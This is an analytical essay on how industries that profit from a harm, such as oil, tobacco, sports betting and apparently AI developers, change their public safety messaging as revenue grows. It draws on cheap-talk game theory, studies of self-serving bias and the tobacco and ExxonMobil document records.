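# How industries that profit from a harm change their safety messaging as revenue grows

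## The claim and how it can be tested

Safety messaging is everything an institution says in public about a harm linked to what it sells or promotes. It includes the warning on a cigarette packet, the slogan at the end of a beer advertisement, the helpline number in a betting app, an executive's testimony to a legislature, and the policy in which an AI developer explains how it tests its models for severe dangers. These institutions often know a good deal about the harm, and they earn money from the activity that causes it. Critics have long suspected that this income influences what the institutions say. The claim is that as an institution earns more from an activity, its public warnings about that activity soften.

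A test of whether revenue growth leads industries that profit from a harm to soften their safety messaging must define what counts as softening and separate the effect of revenue from that of other changes in the same years.

### Condemners and sellers

Some institutions that profit from a harmful activity condemned it first. The clearest case is the American sports leagues, which fought legal betting on their games until 2018 and then signed partnership deals with bookmakers. Others, such as tobacco and alcohol companies, sold the harmful product from the start but changed how they talked about it over the decades.

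The claim is much easier to test on a sports league than on a cigarette company. The test depends on harm-dependent revenue, the share of an institution's revenue that would disappear if the harmful use stopped. The leagues' direct income from betting companies grew from almost nothing, so a reader can compare their statements from before and after that income began. A cigarette company has always depended on the harmful use for nearly all of its revenue. Because that share has hardly changed, it cannot explain why a company said one thing in the 1950s and another around 2000. The claim about sellers therefore has to be weaker. It is that a company with that much at stake concedes the harm as late and as quietly as it can, and that something other than revenue growth determines when it does so.

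AI companies resemble both the leagues and the distillers. Founders of several AI companies warned about the dangers of advanced AI before they had anything to sell, so, as with the leagues, there is a record of what they said before the revenue began. But they also build and sell the product themselves, as a distiller does. Their harm-dependent revenue is hard to estimate, since the same model that helps one customer write software may help another break into it.

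### Four features of a message

"Softer" can refer to at least four features of a message, and they do not have to move together.

Volume is how much an institution says about the harm, measured in statements, pages or airtime. Content is what it says, including its account of the harm (how likely, how bad and for whom) and its stance (whether it wants the activity banned, restricted, tolerated or encouraged). Responsibility framing is whom the institution holds responsible for preventing the harm, whether the user, the company or the state. A commitment is a published promise to act or refrain from acting under stated conditions.

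Responsibility framing is the easiest of these to overlook, because an institution can shift it without saying anything false. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard compared the wording of the oil company's paid advertisements in *The New York Times* with that of its internal documents. The word "consumers" occurs 21 times in the advertisements and never in the internal documents, while "fossil fuel" occurs 9 times in the advertisements and 144 times in the internal documents. Supran told Grist, an environmental news site, that the company's framing presented individuals both as the people who cause climate change and as the people who must solve it.

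An invented example shows how far the features can come apart. Suppose a company rents out electric scooters.

| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 million | $200 million |
| Volume | 4 public statements about injuries | 60 statements, and a reminder in the app before every ride |
| Content | Scooters injure riders; cities should cap their speed | Scooters injure riders; speed caps are one option among several |
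| Responsibility framing | The company must keep riders safe | "Ride smart" |
| Commitment | Withdraw the fleet from any city with more than 5 serious injuries per 100,000 rides | "Take injury data into account" |

The company talks about safety fifteen times as much as it used to, but in year 6 it has no promises left that it could break. People who disagree about whether the company "takes safety seriously" can't settle the question until they say which row they mean. The last row doesn't prove bad faith by itself, because the old threshold may have turned out to be statistical noise in small cities. Finding out would require evidence about why the company changed it.

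### What would count as evidence

The easiest test is to compare the order in which revenue, law and message changed, though this is more useful for ruling explanations out than for establishing one. If an institution softened its message well before the money came, revenue is a poor explanation, but still a possible one, because the institution may have anticipated the money. For example, a league in talks with a bookmaker has reason to watch its words before the first payment. A court ruling that opens a market creates a worse problem, because law and revenue then change almost together and their dates can't show which one changed the message.

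It is more useful to compare similar institutions that earn different amounts from the same source. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) does this for American newspapers' coverage of car safety recalls. Readers want to hear about recalls and carmakers would rather they did not, so editors face opposing pressures. In the published version, which covers recalls between 2000 and 2014, newspapers gave less coverage to the recalls of manufacturers that had advertised more regularly with them over the previous two years. According to the working paper, the gap was wider for more severe recalls, when a warning matters most.

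This design is useful because the law and the national mood are the same for every newspaper, while the advertising money differs. *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking* (Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin, 1992) had earlier used it on a sample of 99 American magazines, to test the charge, common among health professionals, that magazines dependent on cigarette advertising avoided covering the dangers of smoking. But newspapers and magazines are an imperfect stand-in for a sports league or an AI company, because they report on harms from other firms' products. A regression of this kind would also be hard to repeat for sports leagues or leading AI companies, because there are very few of either.

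The remaining test compares what an institution says in private with what it says in public. This gives evidence about whether the people behind a mild public message believed it, a question that dates and regressions leave open.

### ExxonMobil's private and public documents

The best-known comparison of this sort is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017). ExxonMobil had responded to press reports about its early climate research by publishing some of its internal papers and inviting people to read them. Supran and Oreskes read these papers and other material, 187 documents in total. They sorted the documents by how easily the public could get them: internal documents, peer-reviewed papers, other publications such as speeches and conference reports, and "advertorials", which were advertisements written like editorials and printed on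 the opinion pages of *The New York Times*.

They then coded each document's position on whether climate change is real and human-caused, whether it is serious, and whether it is solvable. A document could acknowledge the human role in warming, doubt it, do both, or take no position. Because doubt was reasonable in 1980, they excused doubt that warming was real in documents up to 1990 and doubt that humans caused it in documents up to 1995, the years in which the UN's scientific panel on climate first reached those conclusions. One of them coded every document. Both coded a random subset of 36 and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases.

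| Kind of document | Number | With a position on human-caused warming | Of these, acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. The pattern held for the other topics. The company cast doubt on whether the problem could be solved in 64% of all the advertorials, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed papers. Twenty-four documents mentioned stranded assets, meaning reserves of coal, oil or gas that a company could not use if governments limited emissions, but none of them was an advertorial. Of all the topics that Supran and Oreskes coded, this one bears most directly on future revenue. They estimated the likely readership at tens to hundreds for the scientific papers and in the millions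 for the advertorials.

The 80% figure warrants caution because it rests on 20 documents and depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without the allowance, 61% of the internal documents that take a position mix acknowledgement with doubt, and only 17% acknowledge human-caused warming outright. The internal documents therefore show scientists and managers who thought warming was likely but also dwelt on the uncertainties. The advertorials gave the public only the uncertainties. That is still misleading, but it differs from being privately certain and publicly denying everything.

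The periods do not match well either. All but two of the internal documents predate the UN panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials run from 1989 to 2004. Where the periods overlap, the comparison relies mostly on the peer-reviewed papers, which were public but little read.

ExxonMobil attacked the study on other grounds, as Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that Supran and Oreskes had used a small sample of advertorials from a Greenpeace collection. He also objected that they had compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's research, although the two companies merged only in 1999. The second objection has some force, because a difference between one firm's research and another firm's advertising does not show that either firm contradicted itself.

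Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, responded by citing a 1983 Mobil report that described possible warming and cautioned that it could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In an addendum the same year, they ran a much wider search, covering 1,448 advertisements. This lowered their estimate of the share of advertorials expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 from 81% to 72%. For the merged company alone, from 2000 to 2004, the share was 75% (12 of 16), which answers the objection about the merger, at least for those years.

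Another objection is that the researchers did the coding themselves. Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, whom ExxonMobil hired to review the study, wrote that coders should not know what the researchers hope to find, according to the Washington Free Beacon article *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. This criticism is fair, because agreement between two authors shows that they applied their scheme alike, and an outsider might have applied it differently. But blind coders seem very unlikely to have closed a gap between 80% and 12%, and Supran and Oreskes say the company has not disputed how they coded any single document.

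Despite its fame, the study is limited evidence for the claim about revenue. Supran and Oreskes did not track ExxonMobil's income, and nearly all of an oil company's revenue depends on the harm every year. But the threat to that revenue did change. In a 1980 communications plan, Exxon already noted that governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels. Nine of the advertorials that expressed doubt appeared in 1997, when governments negotiated binding emission limits at Kyoto. This fits the weaker form of the claim, that a seller's message changes with the threat to its sales.

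### Rival explanations

Several other things change an institution's warnings, and any of them can pass for the effect of revenue.

The most innocent explanation for a change in messaging is new evidence about the harm. A company that expressed doubt in 1982 and conceded the harm in 2005 may simply have learned something in between. The allowance for reasonable doubt in the ExxonMobil study is meant to keep such changes out of the count. But new evidence cannot explain why a company tells one audience more than another in the same year.

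A new law can increase the number of warnings without changing what a company believes, because the company has to print what the law requires. A law usually binds every firm in a market on the same day, so if only the firms with the most revenue at stake change their wording, the law alone doesn't explain the change. The effect of lawsuits is harder to predict. Companies have a reason to keep quiet because an admission can help a plaintiff, but silence can also create liability, especially to investors. Lawyers may therefore insist on a warning in a securities filing that the marketing department would never put in an advertisement.

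Public opinion matters because institutions tend to tell people what they already half believe. After 2004, ExxonMobil's advertorials moved from open doubt to acknowledgement. Supran and Oreskes found that of the 15 acknowledging advertorials from 2005 onwards, 14 did so only by implication, mostly by discussing efficiency and technology, and 13 used the word "risk". A company might write this way because the public no longer accepted denial, or because it had re-examined the evidence and was wary of being sued, and the text alone cannot show which.

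The effect of competition is the hardest to predict. A firm that warns its customers may lose them to one that does not, which would make every firm in a crowded market quieter. For newspapers, however, the effect depended on what they were competing for. Beattie and colleagues found that competition for readers, who wanted the warning, reduced favouritism towards advertisers, while competition from online platforms for advertising by companies that preferred silence increased it.

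## Why revenue could change what an institution says

If an institution's warnings soften as its revenue grows, the money could have caused this in several ways. Managers may choose milder words to protect sales. They may come to believe those words, or colleagues who preferred harsher ones may have left. Lawyers and lobbyists also influence what a company says, and they may have reasons to add both warnings and promises as revenue grows. Each mechanism would change the message differently.

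### Cheap talk

A company that knows more about a danger than its customers do, and wants them to worry less about it, is in the position of the "sender" in a well-known model from game theory. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how a well-informed sender advises a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's own. The messages in the model are "cheap talk", which means that sending them has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and binds nobody.

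To apply the model to a seller, let the danger of a product be a number d between 0 and 1. The seller knows d, but the public knows only that every value is equally likely, and it forms an estimate a after hearing the seller's message. The public wants its estimate to be right, so its loss is (a − d)². The seller wants the estimate to be lower than the truth by an amount b, which the public knows, so the seller's loss is (a − (d − b))². Because the losses are squared, large errors are far worse than small ones for both the public and the seller. A distiller, for example, may want people to worry slightly less than they should, but not to think spirits are harmless, because that would soon cause a scandal.

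The seller can't credibly report exact figures in this situation. Suppose the public believed any number the seller gave, and the seller wanted the public's estimate to be 0.1 below the true danger (b = 0.1). A seller who knew that the danger was 0.6 would report 0.5. The public would learn to add 0.1 to every report, so the seller would start to report 0.4, and so on.

Vague messages can remain credible. Suppose the seller wants the public's estimate of the danger to be 0.1 below the true level, and it only ever says "fairly safe", which the public takes to mean 0.35, or "dangerous", which the public takes to mean 0.85. If the danger is 0.6, the seller wants the public to believe 0.5, so it says "fairly safe" because 0.35 is closer to 0.5 than 0.85 is. If the danger is 0.8, the seller wants the public to believe 0.7, so it admits that the product is dangerous because "fairly safe" would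 put the public's estimate too low. The seller switches between the messages at 0.7, where its preferred estimate of 0.6 is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85. The public's interpretations are right on average, because 0.35 is the midpoint of the range from 0 to 0.7 and 0.85 is the midpoint of the range from 0.7 to 1.

The same reasoning limits how many messages the seller can use. At any danger level t where the seller switches messages, its preferred estimate t − b must lie halfway between the public's readings of the two messages. Each reading is the midpoint of a range, so every range must be 4b shorter than the one below it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives the mirror image of this result, for a sender who wants the estimate to be too high. With N messages, the shortest range has length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N. This length must be positive,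 so the seller can use N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| b | Most messages possible | Where the seller switches | What the public concludes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 | 0.27, 0.70 or 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 or 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 or 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | nowhere | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the public's average loss. With b = 0.05, three messages pass the test, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, but four fail it, since 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. From b = 0.25 upward, the seller conveys nothing and the public guesses 0.5, as it would have without a message. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives equivalent thresholds: the limit drops to three messages at b = 1/24, to two at 1/12 and to one at 1/4. These are upper limits, because the public can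 always ignore the seller, who then has no reason to say anything informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original paper's proof that such vague equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem with a sound proof.

In this model, a greater conflict of interest makes the seller's messages vaguer but doesn't mislead the public on average. The most reassuring message is the vaguest, covering dangers up to 0.53 when b = 0.05 and up to 0.9 when b = 0.2. A seller with more at stake therefore says "fairly safe" about dangers it would once have warned about. This would look like softening to an outsider comparing the statements over time, even if every listener correctly allowed for the seller's conflict of interest.

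Vagueness hurts the seller as well. In the quadratic version, the seller's average loss equals the public's average loss plus b². With b = 0.1, the seller loses about 0.041 on average when it has two messages, compared with 0.01 if the public could trust it to report the exact danger. Crawford and Sobel also proved that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. So a seller has some reason to look for a costly signal, which is a statement backed by an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. A promise to withdraw the product if injuries pass a stated number could work, if breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it.

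Revenue enters the model only through b, and more revenue does not have to raise b. Income from the harmful use probably raises it, but a firm that sells to cautious customers may find candour more profitable as it grows. Revenue that depends on the harm therefore matters more here than total revenue.

Experiments support the direction of the prediction better than its exact numbers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' summary of laboratory studies reports that people in the sender's role convey less as interests diverge, but often more than the theory predicts. Their own experiment put eight large language models in that role and told each one the true value, its bias and its payoffs. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes one model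 that too often ignored the required format. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, an exaggeration that a listener can undo by subtracting the bias. Language models are an unusual substitute for a marketing department, though, because their developers train them to be helpful.

### Naive listeners and the cost of lying

The conclusion that nobody misleads the public assumes that the public knows the seller's interests and allows for them. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) drops this assumption for part of the audience. In its model, a share α of receivers take every message literally, and the sender can't tell who they are.

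The sender then distorts its message by b/α. Reversing the direction of the distortion fits the model to a seller who wants the danger to look smaller. If b = 0.1 and half the audience is naive, the seller understates the danger by 0.2, so it reports a danger of 0.8 as 0.6. Sophisticated listeners add the 0.2 back and learn the truth, but naive listeners believe 0.6, which is below the 0.7 the seller prefers. Understating the danger more would widen that gap, which limits how much the seller understates it. The formula fails for small dangers because the seller can't report a danger below zero, and in that range its messages become vague again.

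Sophisticated listeners learn more in this model than in the standard one, at the expense of naive listeners. As the share of naive listeners falls, the seller reveals the truth over a smaller range of dangers. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore warn that teaching people to distrust biased advice may reduce how much information reaches them. Reducing the seller's bias does not have this drawback in their model.

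People may also be naive because their information is out of date. Fans of a sports league that has condemned betting for decades have learned that the league has no stake in betting. If it then starts to earn money from bookmakers, some fans will still read its statements as disinterested, at least until they hear about the deals.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, dropped a different assumption, that lying costs the sender nothing. In his model, the cost rises ever faster with the size of the lie. It might be a penalty after an audit, the effort of falsifying data or discomfort with lying. The sender still distorts almost every message, and the receiver still allows for the distortion. As the cost of lying rises, the sender's messages approach the truth.

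In this model, a seller that reported the danger accurately would make its product seem worse than it is, because the public would assume that the seller had understated the danger as usual. Sellers therefore keep understating the danger, even though doing so hurts them and misleads nobody.

How much a small penalty for lying improves a seller's honesty depends on whether the seller can always claim a lower level of danger. In Kartik's model, the sender works within a range that has a limit, and no penalty for lying, however high, makes the sender reveal everything. *Truth and Deception* (2026) assumes a signal that can take any value, and finds that communication becomes fully informative in its equilibrium even when the penalty is very small. Danger has a lower limit, so Kartik's model probably suits safety warnings better.

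Kartik also extended his model to senders who can be vague or silent without penalty, which connects it to an older literature about senders who can withhold information but can't lie. If courts punished every false statement severely, the makers of the safest products would publish their results. The public would then suspect the silent firms of hiding something, so the makers of the next safest products would publish too, and this would continue until only the most dangerous products had no published results. This depends on the public noticing which firms are silent and inferring that their products are less safe, which a naive public would not do.

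As a company grows, it has more sales to protect, but it also attracts more journalists, regulators and claimants who might catch it lying. Its safety messages could therefore become more or less accurate, depending on which effect is stronger.

### Self-serving bias

The sellers in these models know the truth and choose their words. Managers might also give mild safety messages because they believe them. Self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what benefits oneself as true or fair, could soften a message without any intention to deceive.

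*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested for this bias in 49 pairs of MBA students. The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had read them too. They also knew that a judge had already ruled on the same material, and that this ruling would apply if they didn't settle within 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and the outcome counted towards the students' course grades.

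Before bargaining, the students guessed how much the judge had awarded. The researchers rewarded accurate guesses, so neither side had a reason to exaggerate. In the 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more on average than the defendants (the judge had awarded $30,560), and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. This reduced the gap between the guesses to $4,676, and only one pair (4%) failed to settle.

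Roles were assigned at random, so plaintiffs and defendants were the same kind of people. They also had the same information, so the role alone must have caused the gap. The gap appeared very quickly, whereas an executive may spend twenty years on one side of an argument. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports an earlier experiment in which the size of the bargainers' bias strongly predicted how long their costly strikes lasted, so the bias can persist even when it is expensive.

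Warning people about the bias did not help. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about it in earlier work, the participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Only having to write down the case against themselves changed people's judgement. This is consistent with the explanation in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A company that has to list risks for investors does something similar, although its lawyers may write the list without changing what its executives believe.

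It is harder to establish whether the bias affects experienced professionals. Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the bias among professional negotiators. But lecture notes from MIT point out that the negotiators' answers may have been strategic. A union official who names a high figure as fair may believe it or may be bargaining. The same difficulty arises in inferring a company's beliefs from its public statements.

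The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about revenue, which is that it compared people on opposite sides of a dispute but did not vary how much they stood to gain. It shows that having a stake changes what people believe, but not whether a larger stake changes it more. Most of a company's bias might come with its first million dollars of revenue, with the next billion adding little.

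If bias leads managers to sincerely doubt a harm, their private documents should express as much doubt as their advertisements. ExxonMobil's private documents expressed less, so bias can't fully explain the company's advertising.

### Who stays and who leaves

A company's message can change because its staff change, even if nobody changes their mind. An employee who thinks the product is too dangerous has more reason to leave as the company sells more of it. People who share that view are less likely to apply, and managers may prefer not to hire those who do.

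Hiring can also change what a company says about safety, even if nobody resigns. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and half of them think its product is seriously dangerous. The product sells well, and the company hires another 900 people, who come for the pay or the interesting work. If one in five of the newcomers shares the worry, the number of worried employees rises from 50 to 230, but their share falls from 50% to 23%. A vote on the wording of a public statement that would have been tied before the hiring would now go heavily against them.

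Hiring links revenue growth to messaging quite directly, because revenue pays for new staff. It can also make a company's message harsher rather than softer as the company grows, since a reputation for caution may attract worried people who think they can do more good inside the company than outside it.

Selection and self-serving bias are easy to confuse from outside a company, because both leave it with managers who sincerely think the danger is small. To tell them apart, a researcher has to follow individuals. Under selection, the people who gave the strongest warnings leave and the rest keep their views, whereas under self-serving bias the same people stay and their views change.

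If departures helped cause a change in message, they should come before it. But employees often know about a new policy months before the public does, and some may leave because of it. Resignations shortly before an announcement, like those that preceded some policy changes at AI companies, are therefore weaker evidence than a steady loss of objectors over several years. People also leave to earn more or to start competing firms, so a researcher would need to compare the objectors with colleagues who had similar prospects but no objections.

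### Warnings as a legal defence

The first three mechanisms mostly push towards milder messages, but fear of lawsuits can produce more warnings. In many product liability cases, courts ask whether the maker knew of a danger and told its customers about it. A customer who read a clear warning and used the product anyway has a weaker claim, because the company can argue that the customer accepted the risk. Cigarette companies used the warning labels on their packets to make this argument.

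A warning is worthwhile to a company if it saves more in legal losses than it costs in sales. Suppose a company has a million customers who each pay it $100 a year, and a warning would put off 1% of them. The warning would then cost $1 million a year in revenue. Suppose also that one injured customer sues for $2 million in a typical year, and the warning would reduce the company's chance of losing from 50% to 20%. That would save $600,000 a year on average, so the company would stay quiet. If ten customers sued each year, the warning would save $6 million, and the company would issue it.

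A company starts to warn customers when the number of lawsuits per customer rises, or when juries award more. Having more customers would not be enough by itself, since the sales lost by warning would grow along with the lawsuits. But lawsuits per customer and jury awards may both rise as revenue grows, because lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. They may also rise for reasons unrelated to revenue, such as a scientific study that makes it easier to prove what caused an injury.

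Legal warnings therefore increase the amount of safety messaging. They may be completely accurate, and may even be more alarming than anything else the company publishes. But they present the harm as more the user's responsibility, because they are meant to establish that the user knew about the risk.

A warning written for legal protection may also convey very little. In the cheap-talk model, a message is informative only if the seller would have said something else if the danger had been different. A lawyer who wants protection against every possible claim will recommend the same warning for a danger of 0.3 as for a danger of 0.9. If every firm prints that warning, customers can't use it to tell one product from another. Counting warnings is therefore a poor way to measure candour. Checking whether a company's warnings differ between its safer and more dangerous products is more informative.

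A company can delay warning about a danger because it fears that plaintiffs will use the warning as an admission. The number of warnings may then rise sharply once the company concludes that it can no longer deny the danger in court.

### Promises that keep a law away

Companies also make promises to prevent legislation. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, often when a law threatens it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure to self-regulate. If an industry persuades legislators that it polices its own members, they may decide that a law is unnecessary.

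Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned this idea into an economic model. Consumers would benefit from a strict law, but organising and lobbying for it is costly. Firms can discourage them from doing so by restraining themselves first. The model resembles older ones in which an established company keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less profitable, except that these firms deter their potential opponents by making them better off.

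Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 4. Without any voluntary restraint by the firms, consumers would gain 6 by campaigning, so they campaign. If the firms voluntarily provide restraint worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so consumers don't campaign. To prevent the campaign, the firms have to provide restraint worth slightly more than the value of the law minus the cost of campaigning for it, which is 6 in this example.

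If consumers become better organised and the cost of a campaign falls to 2, the firms have to provide more than 8. If the cost rises to 10 or more, perhaps because a new government has ruled out any such law, the firms don't have to provide anything. Revenue has a secondary effect. Firms that would lose more from a law will go further to prevent it, so their promises may become more generous as revenue grows, as long as a law remains likely.

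Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American firms' releases of toxic chemicals. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to release less. The measure is indirect, however, because places with many conservationists may also have customers and neighbours who press firms to pollute less, whether or not regulation is likely. Some firms may also have cut releases for the simpler reason that it saved money, since pollution can be a sign of inefficient production. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* includes this among the common explanations for voluntary environmental action.

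*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which this sort of self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. In the example, a campaign would have left consumers with a net gain of 6, while self-regulation gives them restraint worth just over 6 without their paying for a campaign. Such promises may be self-interested, as critics say, but the public may still prefer them to a long political fight.

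A factory that installed a filter to prevent a law will probably keep it after the threat of the law has passed, because it has already paid for the filter. But a company can rewrite a published policy whenever it likes, and keeping the policy may cost money every year. The model's reasoning therefore suggests that promises about future conduct should weaken once a law is no longer a threat, unless customers, courts or employees give the company another reason to keep them.

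Voluntary promises may not disappear, though. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest help to firms that meet environmental goals. He argued that these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible, rather than a cheap way for firms to head off a law, as others had treated them. If so, voluntary promises can be common exactly where no law is likely, but they become weaker. The best place to look for this is the wording of the commitments, where "we will" may become "we aim to" and a fixed threshold may become a matter of judgement.

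Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same company at once, but they leave different evidence:

- Cheap talk makes the content vaguer, and reassurance comes to cover dangers that would once have prompted a warning.
- Self-serving bias produces sincere disbelief, so private documents are about as mild as public ones.
- Selection leads the people who object to leave before the message changes, while those who stay keep the views they had.
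- Liability produces more warnings as lawsuits increase, and the warnings place more of the responsibility on the user.
- Self-regulation produces promises while a law is likely, and the promises fade once it is off the table.

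## Tobacco companies: from denial to admission

Lawsuits forced American cigarette companies to release more than 14 million internal documents, so researchers can compare what executives told the public with what they wrote to one another. These documents are unusually good evidence about why an industry changes its safety messaging. For more than forty years, the large companies publicly maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, gave up that position in 1999 and 2000.

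### The Frank Statement

In January 1954, after research had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main manufacturers placed a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. The companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research and cooperate with public health officials.

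George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that if the company had any knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another vice president, James Bowling, repeated the promise to *The Wall Street Journal* in 1972. Weissman did not say how much evidence would be enough or name an outside judge, so Philip Morris could decide for itself whether anyone had proved the harm. The company kept selling cigarettes after it eventually accepted that smoking causes disease.

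The promise of research made it easier for the companies to say that the question was still open. They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, and chose its scientific advisers. Its first scientific chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had sponsored no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists with grants from the council, only one in six said their work was related to smoking and health. Yet in 1985 R.J. Reynolds ran advertisements that called the controversy over smoking an open one and cited the company's funding of independent research.

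### Public denial and private knowledge

Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. A scientist from British American Tobacco toured North American laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people he met believed that smoking causes lung cancer. By the early 1960s, another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He also wrote in 1962 that the company had left many of its findings unpublished because they concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer.

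Executives kept telling the public that the case against smoking was unproven. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous". In 1976, R.J. Reynolds wrote to a man whose father had lung cancer that it did not consider itself responsible in any way. In 1990, it wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and suggested that he pass this on to his pupils.

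In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked in court and in politics but was failing as public relations, because smokers needed more credible reasons to doubt the evidence. The memo makes it hard to believe that the industry was sincerely mistaken, because it describes doubt as something the industry produced for an audience. ExxonMobil's advertisements later dwelt on uncertainties about the climate in much the same way.

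Some executives may have believed what they said, at least at first. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, recalled that in 1953 many officials thought the claims linking smoking to lung cancer would turn out to be false. Self-serving bias could explain that belief in 1953, but is a poor explanation for it in 1990, after the companies' own scientists had been reporting the danger for over thirty years. However, many of the documents that historians quote most often were picked by lawyers suing the industry because they were damaging. They show that some people inside the companies knew of the danger, but not how many.

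### Warning labels as a defence

From 1966, federal law required every packet to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". A second law in 1969 strengthened the wording and barred states from imposing their own health-based requirements on cigarette advertising. Warnings therefore became far more common, but the companies' own account of the harm stayed the same. They didn't use their advertisements to tell smokers what their scientists had found.

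The label also helped the companies in court, as the case of Rose Cipollone showed. She began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury found that Liggett, one of the manufacturers, should have warned her before 1966. But the jury assigned her 80% of the responsibility because she had chosen to run a known risk, so the claim about warnings failed under New Jersey law. The jury still awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising.

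In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 law barred claims that cigarette companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their later advertising, but not claims for fraud, conspiracy or broken promises. This made it much safer, legally, for a company to say nothing beyond the required label than to make a false statement. It also gave future plaintiffs reason to look for evidence that the companies had lied.

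Tobacco companies argued that smokers had freely accepted the risk. Addiction threatened this defence more than cancer did, because a smoker who can't stop is not choosing freely. An internal memo from the Tobacco Institute called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified before a US House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

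In 1994, Philip Morris told Congress that nicotine was not addictive. It also told a federal drug advisory committee that a substance must intoxicate its users to count as addictive, and that smoking does not. Elias, Hendlin and Ling (2018) compared such statements with 153 internal documents in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. Privately, the company had not simply accepted that nicotine was addictive. In a 1996 internal position paper, it conceded that classifying nicotine as addictive "may be good public health" but argued that it "does not appear to be good science". The company's scientists noted that nicotine patches and gum often failed to replace cigarettes, and that some people smoked regularly for years without becoming dependent. They concluded that habit, mood and social setting mattered as well as the drug. This was a reasonable objection to the claim that people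 smoke only for nicotine, but it did not justify telling Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

### What Philip Morris admitted, and when

Tobacco companies made their admissions gradually. In October 1997, Philip Morris told the Senate Judiciary Committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions" and promised not to debate the point in public outside court. In 1998, its chairman, Geoffrey Bible, still said he did not know whether anyone died from smoking.

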